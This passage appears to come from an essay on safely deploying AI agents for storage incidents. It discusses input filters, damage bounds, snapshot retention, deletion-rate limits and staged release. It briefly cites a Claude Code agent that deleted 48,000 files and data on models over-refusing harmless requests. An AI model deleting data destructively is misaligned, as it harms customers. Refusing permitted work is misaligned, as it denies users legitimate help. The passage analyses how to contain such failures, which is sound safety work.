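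Narrowing still requires a way to recognise which cases are outside the limits. Suppose 2% of incidents are unlike anything in the tests, and a filter catches 95% of these but also turns away 5% of ordinary incidents. The uncovered share, u, of the incidents the agent handles then falls from 20,000 to about 1,100 per million, and engineers have to deal with about 7% of all incidents. To get u down to one per million, the filter could miss only about one unfamiliar incident in 20,000.

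The case against narrowing the deployment is that companies buy frontier models for work that nobody can list in advance. If the agent handles only full disks in known states, a short script might do the same job for less money, and engineers still have to handle the difficult incidents at night. Caution can also make a system less useful for the tasks it is allowed to do. In Bhatti and Vaddina's comparison of 44 models, the least harmful model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Users may then turn to a less restricted system, and the company will be tempted to keep adding permissions until the original tests no longer apply.

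Each argument holds for a different kind of work. Narrowing the range of inputs suits repetitive tasks, where it barely reduces the model's usefulness and makes the bounds meaningful. For research and unusual incidents, it would remove the reason for using the model. There, the company can allow unfamiliar inputs but restrict what the agent can damage.

### Limiting permissions and damage

Let D be the greatest damage that one failure can cause. The inequality from the first section then becomes

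**expected damage per decision ≤ D × (C × failure rate in the data + u)**

In that section's example, the bracket came to 26 failures per million decisions, of which 20 were uncovered. If each failure costs up to €1 million because a customer's data are lost, the expected damage is at most €26 per decision. If the company instead keeps deleted snapshots for thirty days and can restore them for at most €500, the limit falls to about one cent per decision, although u is the same and nobody has learned more about the dangerous state.

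D has to be a valid limit in uncovered situations too, so it must not depend on the agent behaving well. The storage system should keep deleted snapshots even if the agent tells it to erase them, and the agent should not have permission to change that setting. A limit on deletion speed works similarly. At ten files a minute, the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files would have deleted about 17 in the same time.

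The company also has to limit the total damage from all copies. If it gives a new version to 1% of customers for the first month, a shared fault that appears in that month affects ten customers instead of 1,000. Bengio and colleagues list staged release among current safety practices, along with access controls and several independent layers of defence. A fault that appears only after the full release still affects every customer, so the other limits have to remain in place.

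Such limits are easier to check than the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, but they can fail. In the four cybersecurity incidents before the one in July 2026, a configuration error was enough to defeat such a limit. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak those records, and nobody can make them secret again after thirty days.

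With these precautions, the research agent can try unfamiliar storage designs on disposable servers that hold no customer data and are not connected to the live network. Most of its failures there waste only a little computing time. But once someone puts a design into use, its faults can destroy data even if the agent does nothing further. Engineers can review the design first, but they may know as little as the agent does about how a new kind of storage fails.
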